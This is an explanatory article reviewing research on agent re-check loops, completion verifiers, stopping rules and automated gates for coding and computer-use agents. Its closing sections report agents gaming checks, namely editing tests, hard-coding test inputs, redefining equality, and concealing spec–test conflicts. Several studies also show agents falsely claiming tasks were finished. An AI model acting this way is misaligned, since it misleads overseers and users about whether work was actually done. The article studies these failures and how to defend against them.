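These models are nearly two years old. Newer agents can work for much longer without help, but they still differed in persistence later in 2025. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), a similar test with astrophysics papers, the best agent's median run lasted more than 12 times as long as the worst agent's. The longer runs may not have caused the better results, since a more capable agent also finds more useful things to do.

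In February 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested whether coding products' own harnesses improve results. It estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly the same time horizon in Claude Code as in a plain loop of actions and results, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of resampled datasets. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex than in METR's general-purpose harness in only 14.5% of them, though that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

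METR also raised the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the estimate barely changed. A higher limit does little for an agent that controls when it submits. In one run, Opus reached the last step of its plan, assessed its solution as not very good, and submitted it anyway. METR thought prompts against giving up early might help moderately.

The comparison predates both goal modes, so it isn't direct evidence about re-check loops. It does give a reason not to assume that a feature raises scores just because a developer built it into a product. The choice of harness can still affect results. On LoopsBench, before any continuation, GPT-5.4 resolved 15 tasks in Codex, 14 in Claude Code and five in mini-SWE-agent.

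### Whether clearing the context helps

Li and colleagues also compared four kinds of loop. Ralph came last, and Claude Code's dynamic workflows, in which a coordinating agent assigns parts of the task to workers with their own contexts, came first. This order may not reflect the loops themselves, because an appendix shows that each loop ran with a different model and that three of the runs left out ten of the 112 tasks.

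| Loop | Model | Tasks resolved | Regressions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ralph | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8 of 102 (7.8%) | 0.17 |
| Claude Code goal mode | Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 of 102 (17.6%) | 0.13 |
| Codex goal mode | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 102 (20.6%) | 0.34 |
| Dynamic workflows | Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 of 112 (24.1%) | 0.36 |

Li and colleagues say that this is not a controlled comparison, and the main results show that a ranking would be misleading. Opus 4.7 with the ordinary outer loop resolved 28 tasks, while the newer Opus 4.8 with dynamic workflows resolved 27.

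Ralph's score is the strangest because the ten tasks missing from its run don't fully account for it. Opus 4.7 resolved 19 tasks in Claude Code with no outer loop. Even if all ten missing tasks were among those 19, nine would remain, and Ralph resolved only eight. Fresh restarts can't be the reason either, because the ordinary outer loop also starts fresh sessions on the same files and reached 25.0% with the same model. The cause could be a different prompt, a shorter time limit or a technical fault, but the paper doesn't explain the score.

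GPT-5.5 in Codex allows a more useful comparison. It resolved 14.3% of tasks without a loop, 21.4% with fresh sessions and 20.6% in goal mode, which keeps the conversation. Both kinds of loop improved on no loop by similar amounts, which suggests that continuing mattered more than clearing the context. The evidence is only suggestive because the task sets differ slightly and the goal-mode run may have included some restarts. The paper reports about 33 context renewals per goal-mode run but counts restarts and compactions together.

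The regression counts don't show which loop is safer. A regression here is a snapshot of the files in which at least one previously passing test fails, and the four loops averaged between one regression every three runs and one every eight. Ralph's low count may only reflect its low success, which left it less working code to break. The counts also combine the first session with later ones, and only regressions in the later sessions could show whether sending the agent back does damage.

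The theoretical case for clearing the context comes from Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*. In this model, the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀. Every later attempt has the failed work in its context and succeeds with a lower probability p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is then:

```
success = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)
```

Yang applies the formula to results published by Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified at the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, three attempts would have solved 98.6%. The formula fits the published results if p₁ is 11.3%. Yang attributes this steep drop in the success rate to the failed work left in the context.

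The fit is no evidence for that explanation, because a formula with one free value and one result left to match will nearly always fit. The drop could just as well arise because the tasks left after a failed attempt are mostly ones that the agent can't solve. Yang's data include two agents that made fresh, independent attempts. Within five attempts, USEagent's success rate rose from 33.2% to 49.5% and OpenHands's from 26.8% to 44.1%. The same formula gives a p₁ of about 7% for both, although their later attempts had no failed work in context. Yang attributes these results to differences in task difficulty and treats them as a separate phenomenon, but such differences could also explain Verdent's result.

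Clearing failed calls from the context can even make an agent more repetitive. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 24 simulated office tasks with at most six steps each. The standard harness kept every failed tool call and its error message in the context, and 31% of the failed calls were exact copies of an earlier failure. When the harness deleted each failed call and its message, the figure rose to 80%. Success fell from 42% to 33%, a difference that could be chance with so few tasks.

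Deleting the failure restored the context that had produced it. The model always chose the most likely next token, so it usually made the same call again. Verma's retries worked better when the failure wasn't mentioned, but they could only have helped because the model's answers varied from one attempt to the next.

Leaving the failed call in place also made models more likely to repeat it. Gumaan measured how likely six small models were to choose the failed call over three alternatives. The call's average probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after the harness had recorded it, mainly because the models copied text already in their context. In the office tasks, replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong reduced exact repeats to 16%, and blocking the failed text reduced them to 8%. Neither change raised the success rate, so repetition was evidently not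 the main obstacle for this model.

The largest model Gumaan tested had 1.7 billion parameters, and the effect weakened with size, so the numbers don't apply to current coding agents. A fresh coding session also rarely starts from the same state as the previous one, because the files have usually changed. But when a session misses a mistake and changes nothing, the next one starts from the same prompt and files, and may well miss it too.

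### Whether the agents verified anything

LoopsBench lets every agent check its work by reading and running the tests attached to each unit. The first prompt also suggests that agents write their own tests. Claude Code wrote an average of 28 per task and Codex 24, compared with 44 in the original test suites. Fewer than half of the agents' tests failed on the starting code and passed on the reference solution, as a test of new behaviour should. The others either passed on the starting code or failed on the reference solution.

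The paper doesn't report whether the later sessions found errors in finished units or only completed the missing ones. Li and colleagues note that some unresolved units had empty patches and that agents skipped harder requirements in favour of easier ones, so some work was left unfinished. For each of Opus 4.7's nine extra tasks, a researcher could use the saved snapshots to check whether the failing units were missing or wrong when the first session ended. If they were missing, a list of unfinished requirements might have been enough, without any re-checking.

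Separating the causes fully would take more versions of the experiment. One would run a single session that can't end until it has used as many tokens as the loop, which would measure the effect of budget. Another would send the agent back the same number of times with its conversation intact, which would isolate the effect of clearing the context. A third would restart the agent with the list of missing units but forbid it to revisit finished ones, and any advantage the full loop still had would come from verification.

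In *AgentBrew*, Jiang and Huang (2026) removed a retry loop from a system and measured the difference. They call it a Ralph loop, but unlike an agent checking its own work, the agent in this loop is told whether its answer is right and gets advice from a stronger model. A weaker model, Qwen3-14B, attempts a training problem. If the environment reports that the answer is wrong, the stronger model, DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1, reads the attempt and writes a note on how to avoid the mistake. The weaker model then retries the problem with the note, and if the new answer passes, the system can store the note for later problems. Without the loop, the stronger model still writes notes, but the system decides whether to store them without testing them first.

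During training, the full system solved 92.2% of MATH problems, compared with 89.6% without the loop. On GSM8K, the figures were 91.3% and 87.6%. Jiang and Huang describe these gains as a direct effect of the loop, but their counts suggest a different explanation. The full system recorded 78 failures on MATH. It stored notes for 28 after a successful retry, stored notes for 20 without one, and rejected the notes for the other 30. These groups account for all 78 failures, so problems solved on a retry still count as failures.

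The 92.2% therefore appears to be the success rate of first attempts. The retry can't have raised it directly, though better notes from earlier problems could have. The 2.6-point difference on MATH may also be partly due to chance, because it is only about twice its standard error.

The retry helped more than the headline figures suggest, correcting at least 28 of the 78 failures on MATH (36%) and 44 of the 87 on GSM8K (51%). However, the environment's feedback on whether answers were correct set the catch rate in the catch-and-fix formula to 1 and the false-alarm rate to 0, and the stronger model's advice raised the fix rate. On new problems, where the weaker model had the stored notes but only one attempt, the full system scored 76.0% on MATH and 88.2% on GSM8K, compared with 75.6% and 84.6% for the version without the loop.

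## Experiments that change who or what judges completion

Sending an agent back to finished work may help because the agent looks a second time, or because it receives new evidence. The difference matters to developers because a second request takes only one line of prompt, while new evidence requires a test, a measuring tool or another judge. Several experiments from 2026 varied the judge, or what the judge could see, and so come closer to separating these two explanations.

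### Measuring a part before claiming that it is done

In *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026), four models designed mechanical parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes, by writing computer-aided design code. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each attempted 13 tasks three times, for a total of 156 attempts per condition. A program measured every finished part against the specification, so the grade didn't depend on a model's judgment. An attempt counted as a silent failure if the code produced a valid part and the agent claimed completion, but the part missed at least one requirement.

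In the simplest condition, the agent wrote its code once and could not run it. In the measuring condition, the harness ran each version and returned the part's dimensions, volume and hole positions, without the target values or any verdict. If the agent claimed completion in the same message as new code, the harness rejected the claim and prompted the agent to review the measurements first. The agent had four turns, plus one to confirm. In the last condition, one model acted as planner, coder and checker in turn, and the checker judged the part from the same measurements.

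| Condition | Right part | Wrong part, claimed | Wrong part, not claimed | No valid part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 100 | 22 | 0–1 | 33–34 |
| Measure before claiming | 121 | 5 | 21–22 | 8–9 |
| Separate checker | 96 | 4 | 3 | 53 |

Some of the published counts are totals over all three conditions, which is why a few cells are ranges.

Measuring first raised success from 64.1% to 77.6% and cut silent failures from 22 to 5, but the two improvements have different causes. The 21 additional correct parts match a fall of about 25 in attempts whose code produced no valid part. The number of valid parts with the wrong shape rose slightly, from 22 or 23 to 26 or 27. Silent failures fell because the agents mostly stopped claiming that such parts were finished. This helps an engineer, since 96.0% of completion claims were now correct instead of 64.1%, but each wrong part is still a failed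 task. Some of the agents may have run out of turns while still revising.

The 13.5-point gain also overstates what a completion gate would add to an ordinary coding agent, which can already run its own code. A mistake in the study provides a fairer comparison. In the original measuring condition, the harness accepted a completion claim submitted with new code, so an agent could write a first draft, add the word DONE and end the run before seeing any measurements. Rodrigues and colleagues found this loophole in an audit midway through the study, closed it and repeated the runs. Because they had changed two things in the harness, they ran another 156 attempts with only the old claim rule restored.

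Under the old rule, success was 64.1%, the same as without measurements, and there were 14 silent failures instead of 5. Agents could measure and revise under both rules, and only the rule about claims differed, so the researchers credit discipline in making claims rather than iteration.

That reading is right about the rule but slightly underrates iteration. The reported rates imply that roughly 30 more claims under the old rule came with code that produced no valid part. An agent would be unlikely to claim success after seeing such a result, so many of those runs probably ended before the agent received any feedback. The new rule gave these agents both a measurement and another turn. No version of the experiment rejected the claim and asked the agent to check again without measurements, so the study can't show how much the extra turn helped on its own.

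The difference in success between the two rules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013). The difference in silent failures is less certain (p = 0.056), and Qwen3.7-Max had more of them under the new rule (two) than under the old one (none). The old-rule attempts by Sonnet and Qwen also took place three months later than the rest. One task, an L-shaped bracket with an ambiguous specification, accounts for 13 of the 31 silent failures in the table. Excluding that task, measuring first still cut silent failures from 16 to 2 of 144.

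An agent may not act on evidence that its work is wrong. In one run, DeepSeek designed a flanged bushing whose central hole stopped halfway through. The measurements showed a depth of 15 mm instead of the specified 30 mm. The agent noted in its reply that the hole was half the required length, but still claimed that the task was complete.

### A different judge with the same evidence

The checker condition looks like a test of fresh context, since the same model judged the same measurements in a separate role. With the checker, 95.5% of claims were right, about the same as with measuring first, but success was only 61.5%. The checker held back 11 of the 96 right parts. Of the seven wrong parts that were valid at the end, it stopped three and passed four.

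In 53 of the 60 failures, the code never produced a valid part, so the checker could not help. The coder in this condition received the checker's notes but not the program's error output, and Rodrigues and colleagues think this made its code crash more often. The result is better evidence against passing feedback through an intermediary than against judging in a separate context.

Dastidar's evaluation of his own company's product contains a more direct comparison of judges. One of its benchmarks has 400 spreadsheet tasks, in which every cell of the answer area must match a reference. Claude Opus 4.6 writes the formulas through a library that doesn't calculate them, so it doesn't receive the resulting values. The product's verification loop recalculates the workbook in LibreOffice, reads the values and passes them to a small model that the company trained for this comparison. If the small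 model flags a discrepancy, Opus corrects the workbook and the check repeats, up to two passes.

The full product solved 91.25% of the tasks, 11 points more than the 80.25% listed for Opus alone on the public leaderboard. Dastidar attributes 9.5 of those points to prompts and scaffolding and 1.5 to the loop, which turned six failures into successes. The leaderboard result came from a different harness with a three-line prompt, so the 9.5-point difference is only a rough comparison of the two setups.

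The counts for the loop itself fit the catch-and-fix formula. It ran on 397 workbooks, of which 357 were right and 40 wrong.

```
catch rate c = 8 flagged / 40 wrong       = 0.20
fix rate r   = 6 repaired / 8 flagged     = 0.75
gain         = (40 / 397) × 0.20 × 0.75   ≈ 1.5 points
```

With no false alarms, the breakage term is zero. The agreement doesn't test the formula, though, because the rates come from the same six repairs, and the product simplifies to 6/397.

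These numbers are very small, so the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 35% for the catch rate and from about 41% to 93% for the fix rate. Dastidar also reports that 26 tasks went into a second pass after the agent had changed its output in the first, and that 22 of those passed, which is hard to reconcile with the verifier flagging only eight workbooks. If the loop prompted changes that don't count as flags, the six rescues may not capture its full effect. The more solid finding is that the verifier, a model trained for the job, approved 32 wrong workbooks, or four in five, even though it was given the recalculated values.

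When Dastidar had Opus, the model that had written the spreadsheets, do the comparison, the loop rescued two tasks instead of six. He takes this to mean that the loop depends on an independent observer. That is plausible, but the evidence is one run with a difference of four tasks, or one percentage point, and he treats differences below about three points as unresolved. If the two judges were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to two would still occur about 29% of the time.

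The swap also changed the checker's training, because the small model was specially trained to compare cells and Opus was not. That training included explanations written by Opus 4.6, so the small model was not fully independent of the model it checked. Testing a strong general model from another provider could have separated the effect of independence from the effect of training, and Dastidar lists that test as missing.

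### Asking again without new evidence

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested the simplest form of re-check. They placed models at set points in scripted conversations about scheduling and customer support, where a program tracked how much of the task was done, and asked for a progress report. In 820 cases across six models, the model reported a half-finished task as completed. When asked the same question again, the models repeated the wrong answer all 820 times. Deleting the wrong report from the conversation before asking again corrected at most 0.6% of any model's answers.

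The result shows that a wrong judgement can be very stable when the evidence stays the same. It doesn't show that an agent never changes its mind, because the models could only answer, not open a file or call a tool, and all the cases began with an error. Repeating a question can still fix an oversight. When a model had merely left out the report, a direct question got the right answer 98% of the time in a separate set of 2,654 requests.

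A more elaborate question may not work better if the judge sees the same screen as the agent. In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) adapted a completion verifier from an earlier system and tested it with small computer-use agents. Whenever the agent tried to stop, the same model received a new prompt with the task, the recent actions and the current screenshot. The prompt instructed it to be extremely strict, to require visible evidence for every requirement, and to prefer rejecting finished work over accepting unfinished work. After a rejection, the agent received the verifier's reason and a list of missing steps.

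On 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B succeeded 35.31% of the time without the verifier and 34.22% with it. With three to five runs of each version, chance could explain a difference this small, but there is no sign that the verifier helped.

The verifier was far more lenient than its instructions. Lee and Choi counted its verdicts in 229 tasks and compared them with how each task ended:

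| Verdict | Task failed | Task succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the claim | 95 | 113 |
| Rejected the claim | 17 | 4 |

By this count it caught about 15% of the failures. After 73.4% of rejections, the agent simply claimed completion again.

The table can't show how much correct work the verifier rejected. OSWorld grades only the final state, so in the four tasks that succeeded after a rejection, the work may already have been correct, or the agent may have used the rejection to complete it. If the agent spoiled correct work after a rejection, the task would appear among the 17 failures. Separately, 24.1% of rejections came in tasks that eventually succeeded, and the same ambiguity applies to that figure. The researchers also set up the verifier as a baseline for comparison with their own method, so they had less reason to tune it.

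In the paper's own method, when the agent proposes to stop, the harness samples four more proposals for the next action from the same model in the same context. It lets the agent stop only if all four are also proposals to stop. Otherwise, it discards the proposals to stop and carries out one of the other actions. In one run, the agent had attached a document to an email and declared that it had shared the file. Three of the additional proposals were to click Send, so the harness clicked it.

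With OpenCUA-7B and a limit of 100 steps, this raised success from 26.06% to 30.60% over five runs. A majority vote reached only 27.24%, because the model voted to stop too readily. The method used no new evidence and no second model, so asking again evidently can help. False completions fell by about 70 per run, but successes rose by only about 16, and about 45 more attempts reached the step limit.

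Resampling can catch a mistake only if the model's samples disagree about it. OpenCUA's proposals to stop were unanimous in 40.8% of cases, compared with 88.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and Lee and Choi left the method switched off for Qwen3-VL-8B. The 820 repeated reports look like an extreme case, with models so consistent in their answers that another sample would have added nothing. Resampling also had a practical advantage over the strict verifier because its rejections came with a concrete next action, whereas the verifier's criticism left a weak agent to think of one.

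### Letting software decide when to stop

A harness could check the state of the task directly instead of relying on a judge, but few do so by default. Wang and colleagues surveyed 17 agent frameworks and found that 13 end a run based on the model's own claim that the task is complete.

One experiment measured the effect of the stopping rule by replaying 336 recorded runs under two different rules. The first required the agent to add progress markers to its messages, and ended the run if a marker was missing or signaled completion. Under the second, software tracked the simulated environment and used its state to determine whether work remained. Correct endings rose from 114 with the markers to 164 with the software.

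The replay needed no new model calls because a stopping rule depends only on what has happened so far. The researchers could cut each recording where the rule would have ended the run. Both rules therefore applied to identical actions, so random variation between runs can't explain the difference. The marker rule cut off 70 runs, 50 of which finished when the software let them continue.

Only eight of those 70 were premature claims of completion. The other 62 ended because the agent forgot its marker, whereas a re-check loop such as Anthropic's Ralph plugin continues when the marker is missing. Most of the improvement from 114 to 164 therefore comes from removing a strict formatting rule, and catching false completions can explain at most eight of the 50 extra endings. The software could also read the true state of a simulated task, an advantage few real harnesses have. Even so, 172 of the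 336 runs never finished under either rule.

A replay can't show how an agent would respond to being told to continue, because the recorded agent never received that message. Wang and colleagues tested this in live runs of two-step tasks, with 576 runs per version. Whenever the agent stopped early, software with access to the task's true completion status prompted it to continue. With one wording of the prompt, 40.8% of runs succeeded and 59.0% stalled. Success reached 81.1% when the prompt also authorised the agent to use default values for anything the user hadn't specified.

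The judge was equally accurate in both versions, so the 40-point difference came from the message. Many agents had evidently stopped to wait for information or permission, and a message correctly stating that the task was unfinished provided neither. In the catch-and-fix formula, detection was perfect, but the fix rate stayed low until the harness supplied what the agent was missing. Permission to fill in defaults suited these scripted scenarios, where any reasonable default was acceptable, but it could cause harm elsewhere.

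### Repeating actions that have already taken effect

Knowing the true state matters even more when the agent's work affects things outside its own files. Unlike writing the same file twice, sending the same email twice creates a duplicate. An agent can easily do this if a server carries out a request but the reply gets lost. The agent sees a timeout, assumes the request failed and repeats it.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested an agent running Google's Gemini Flash-Lite with simulated tools that sometimes timed out after acting, showed outdated information or completed only part of a request. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice. One version of the agent retried after any error. In the other version, the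 harness first read the external state and retried only if the intended effect was absent.

At the highest fault level, with 25 runs per task, blind retrying produced duplicates in 72% of the customer runs and 76% of the invoice runs. Checking before retrying reduced both to 20%. Success rose from 64% to 100% on the customer task, but only from 96% to 100% on the invoice task. Duplicate entries usually didn't stop the final invoice record from being right, so an evaluation that graded only the final record would have missed most of the harm.

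The remaining duplicates show a limit of checking, which is that a check made before the state has updated finds nothing and permits a repeat. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues therefore let their check return "unknown" as well as true or false. When it returns "unknown", the harness waits and checks again. They also attach an idempotency key to each request, a label that lets a server recognise and ignore repeats. The check has to cover the whole intended effect, because one that looked only for an invoice record would accept a record with the amount missing.

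In a separate comparison at the middle fault level, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, one that checked and then retried in 72%, and one that only retried in 58%. The gap between 80% and 72% could be due to chance, but checking clearly mattered more than retrying. The retry-only agent was a weak baseline because its prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out the keys.

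The study was about single failed calls, not re-check loops, but a loop creates more chances for the same error. An agent may resend an email after a message rejects its finished work, especially if it has restarted fresh and no file records the first email. For such tasks, the re-check prompt should include an instruction to find out what has already happened before acting.

### Which kinds of independence the experiments tested

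People who recommend an independent judge may mean a different model, a different context or a different source of evidence. These experiments varied all three, but rarely one at a time.

| Comparison | Judging model | Context | New evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD, measure before claiming | Same | Same | Measurements | 64.1% to 77.6% success |
| CAD, separate checker | Same | Separate | Measurements | 64.1% to 61.5% success |
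| Spreadsheets, trained verifier | Different | Separate | Recalculated values | 6 of 400 tasks rescued |
| Spreadsheets, author as verifier | Same | Not stated | Recalculated values | 2 tasks rescued |
| Desktop tasks, strict verifier | Same | New prompt | None | 35.3% to 34.2% success |
| Desktop tasks, unanimous samples | Same | Same | None | 26.1% to 30.6% success |
| Progress reports, same question | Same | Same | None | 0 of 820 errors corrected |

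Giving the judge new evidence has the strongest support. The CAD agents improved without a second model or a fresh context once the harness made them look at measurements before claiming completion. This support is indirect, because the agents also got another turn. New evidence also helps only as far as the judge can interpret it and the agent can act on it. The spreadsheet loop had new evidence but gained little, because its verifier missed most of the errors that the recalculated values could have exposed.

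The evidence for having a different model judge completion is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. Only the spreadsheet experiment changed the judge while keeping the evidence the same, and its result rests on six rescues against two. The critics that Zhang and colleagues tested differed from the gates in several ways besides the model, so that comparison can't show whether a different model helps.

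These experiments don't clearly show that checking work in a separate context helps. The CAD checker had a separate context and did worse than the agent that read its own measurements, though the loss of direct error messages may explain that. Deleting the earlier report from a conversation changed almost none of the 820 wrong answers. Both results come from short tasks, so a separate context could still help in long sessions, where the original context contains hours of failed attempts.

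A cleaner experiment would save the files when the agent first says it is finished, then run six versions from that point. The judge would be the same session, a fresh session of the same model, or a different model, each with and without new measurements. Every version would use the same instructions and send its findings back to the original agent, so that the effect of a better judge couldn't be confused with the effect of a better way of delivering feedback.

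## How a loop can certify bad work

An external check keeps the model's opinion out of the decision to stop, but someone has to write the check, and a loop with a bad check will report bad work as finished. Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for bad checks in a catalogue of 69 loops they had built and released. The loops cover jobs such as balancing accounts, completing contracts and fixing code, and all their checks had passed review. The researchers deliberately damaged finished work and counted how often the checks still accepted it.

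### Worker, gate and budget

A loop in their design has a worker, a gate and a budget. The worker is the agent. The gate is a program that reads the finished files and accepts or rejects them, and the budget caps attempts, time and tokens. The gate must be independent of the worker, and making it a separate program isn't enough. It must not read the agent's account of the work, and the agent must not be able to change the gate's code or reference data. A test stored alongside the work usually fails this condition because the agent can edit it.

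Whoever writes a loop lists the protected files before the run. After every turn, the harness scans the folder and stops the run if a protected file has changed. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this against workers built to cheat. One simply declared the work complete, one edited the gate, and one planted a configuration file that changes which tests run. None of them got its work accepted. Protecting files can't stop a worker from deleting its own work, because an agent has to be able to change its own files, so only the gate can catch that.

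The same list determines what should happen when a gate can't read a file. If the agent wrote the file, the gate should reject it so that the agent can fix it. If the file is the gate's own reference data, another attempt is pointless and the run should stop. In 24 of the catalogue's checks, an empty or malformed file from the agent wrongly stopped the run. This also distorted the early measurements, because 84 of the 233 test cases were excluded as "could not run" and the gates looked perfect on the rest.

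### Why repairs need a limit that never resets

A single loop capped at ten attempts ends after at most ten. It is harder to guarantee that a run ends when several loops form a chain and a later step fails because of a mistake in an earlier one. The harness then sends the work back and re-runs the earlier step and everything that depends on it, giving each of those steps new attempts. The repair needs these attempts, but granting them resets the counters that would have ended the run. If the count of repairs resets too, a writing step and a testing step can pass the same unsolved problem back and forth forever without either exceeding its own limit.

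Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore use one repair count for the whole run and never reset it. If R is the number of repair rounds allowed and each step has its own cap m, then:

```
total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)
```

A run with three steps, ten attempts per step and two rounds of repair can use at most 90 attempts, a limit the user can work out before starting. Counting repairs separately for each step would also ensure that the run ends, as long as the counts never reset. The harness reads the count from its log because a count held in memory would return to zero after a crash.

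A second limit stops the run after a set number of consecutive attempts that change nothing. With the limit set to three, a worker that never made progress stopped after three attempts instead of ten. Real agents took a median of 48 seconds per turn, so this saves almost six minutes.

Capping the number of attempts limits waste but can't make a hopeless run succeed. In a comparison of four agents, one used up all its attempts on every loop while the others succeeded on the first try. The researchers had started the failing agent without permission to write files, and it also saved its work outside the folder that the gate read. When they tested it separately, it reported that it had created and verified the file.

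A loop can also exceed its declared cap. All 69 loops declared a time limit, but the harness checked it only between attempts, so one loop with a limit of 120 seconds ran a single attempt for more than 300. Fixing this revealed that 65 of the loops mistakenly allowed only 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, barely enough for one real turn. Nobody had noticed, because the demonstration worker needed only 0.4 seconds per attempt. The harness now enforces the limit during each attempt, and the loops allow 90 seconds per attempt. Anyone who relies on a cap can test it by setting it low enough that an ordinary run should exceed it.

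### Testing a gate with damaged work

The method comes from mutation testing, in which programmers insert faults into a program to see whether its tests detect them. Bhardwaj and colleagues started with work that an agent had finished and the gate had accepted. They then ran a script that emptied the file or replaced its contents with blank space or filler text. The script also made harmless edits, to test for false alarms. It classified each edit as harmful or harmless before making it, without access to the gate. If the person who wrote a gate also picks the faults, the test mostly covers faults that person already had in mind.

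Emptying a file is crude, so the researchers also had five coding agents write subtler damage. The agents saw each loop's purpose and the finished work, but not the check. They had to satisfy the wording of the requirement while defeating its purpose. They kept the required headings of a confidentiality agreement but negated the obligations underneath. They got a password past a scanner for secrets by renaming the field "passwd". For a loop that requires a test for every module, they wrote a test that imported nothing and checked nothing. The damaged work exposed 16 defects in the gates.

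The researchers catalogued 47 defects. They describe them all as vacuous checks, which pass because the thing to be checked is missing, but their breakdown is more mixed. In 20 cases a gate accepted damaged work, and in 14 a gate still did so after a partial fix. In two cases a gate rejected correct work, and in 11 a gate reported that it couldn't run when it should have rejected the work. At most 34 separate gates therefore accepted bad work, and probably fewer, since the same gate may appear both before and after a partial fix.

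### Checks that pass when nothing is there

One loop gives the agent accounts that don't balance. To pass the loop's check, total debits must equal total credits and every transaction must have a category. An empty file meets both conditions, because both totals are zero and there are no transactions to categorize, so the easiest way to pass is to delete the accounts. The prompt forbids deleting rows, but no check enforces this.

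In another case, the gate itself was the reason there was nothing to check. It was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations to the law reports in a reference file. It missed citations to any other report, and invented citations are especially likely to name one. When the researchers tried an invented case, the gate found no citations and accepted the document.

Reviewers miss these faults because every line of the check is correct, including the rule that debits should equal credits. The remedy is to require evidence that the work exists before checking anything else. The accounts gate now holds a list of the original transactions and rejects the work if any are missing, which also catches an agent that deletes only the transactions that make the check fail. But if the list is too strict, the gate will reject legitimate changes.

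### Checks that take the answer from the thing they check

Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check self-attested if the thing it examines can supply the value that decides the result. Their harness, for example, records which gate accepted each piece of work. It took that name from the gate itself, so a gate could enter another gate's name. In another case, an installer's test ran against a stand-in that accepted every installation. The test passed, but the installer failed on the many real systems that refuse that kind of installation.

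Adding an existence requirement doesn't help here, because nothing is missing. The harness has to get the value from a source the examined part can't control. Two commercial coding agents audited the code and found three such faults, all in the harness or its tests rather than in an agent's work. This shows that the fault occurs, but not how often.

Some popular loops also depend on values that the agent supplies. The Ralph plugin relies on the agent's promised phrase, and Claude Code's goal mode takes the turn count from the agent's report. A harness that counts the turns and runs the tests itself avoids both problems.

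### What the 23.3% rate implies for other gates

The repaired gates accepted none of the 209 harmful edits that had guided their repair. That result alone would put the false-acceptance rate below about 2%. The researchers then tested the unchanged gates on a new kind of damage, which kept the structure of the work but removed its content. Documents kept their headings with nothing underneath, and functions kept their names but did nothing. The gates accepted 23.3% of these damaged results.

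The gates accepted 21 of 67 such results. On review, seven of the 21 were acceptable work. For instance, emptying every test does satisfy a rule that no test may contain a fixed delay. Without those seven, the gates accepted 14 of the remaining 60, or 23% (95% interval 14% to 35%). The review didn't cover the 46 rejected results, so if some of those were also acceptable work, the true rate is somewhat higher.

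Three of the 14 came from an incomplete repair. The researchers had earlier fixed a gate that accepted a set of operating instructions with all seven headings and no text, but three other gates, for privacy and confidentiality documents, still had nearly the same fault. The original edits couldn't reveal it because they removed the headings as well as the text.

The 23.3% can't be taken as a general rate for how often gates accept bad work, because one team wrote all of these gates and the damage was artificial. A working agent probably seldom hands in a contract with empty clauses, so the rate in use could be much lower. But a gate that accepts a contract with no text would hardly catch a subtle mistake, the kind strong agents tend to leave. More generally, a gate with zero failures on the tests used to repair it may still fail the next kind of test. A developer can test for this quickly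 by running the gate on two damaged versions of a good result, one with the result deleted and one with its contents removed but its structure intact.

Developers can also require both the gate and a model judge to accept the work. For any single version of the work, adding the judge can't increase false acceptances, because the gate still has to pass it, but it can increase false alarms. The guarantee is weaker over a whole loop because if the judge rejects correct work, the agent keeps changing it, and both checks may later accept a version that the agent has broken.

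### Agents that satisfy the tests instead of the task

In those experiments, the researchers caused the damage. An agent in a loop receives each rejection and can adapt by satisfying the check without doing the task.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often coding agents cheat to pass tests. It altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. An agent could then pass only by breaking the specification or tampering with the tests, so the pass rate was the cheating rate. The agents, 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, edited the tests, wrote code that recognised the test inputs, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

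The researchers also varied the number of attempts. When agents could submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed, average success on ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and cheating on impossible ones rose from 33% to 38%. These changes aren't directly comparable, because most real tasks have tests that an honest solution can pass. But they show that the same feedback can encourage agents both to fix their work and to cheat.

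Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also lowered success on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that drop and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write code tailored to the particular test inputs.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar experiment on newer models with 20 small Python tasks. One task was to recognise palindromes while ignoring punctuation, but one of its five tests passed only if the code rejected "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Each model attempted every task six times, under different prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 86% of episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. The three models that cheated recognised the contradiction in 95% of episodes but clearly disclosed it in only 27%.

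In some prompts, Ozer and Nti told the agent that it had failed repeatedly, as might happen in a loop. Neither this nor a warning that a human would review every change had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. But when they added one sentence saying that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, seven models, including all those that had cheated, didn't cheat in any of 280 episodes.

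This suggests that much of the cheating was a response to conflicting instructions. The original prompt included an instruction to follow the specification, but also a statement that the task would be accepted once all tests passed. An agent could reasonably have put the tests first, though that doesn't excuse hiding the conflict. A re-check loop that runs until the tests pass creates the same conflict, and its prompt could easily include the sentence.

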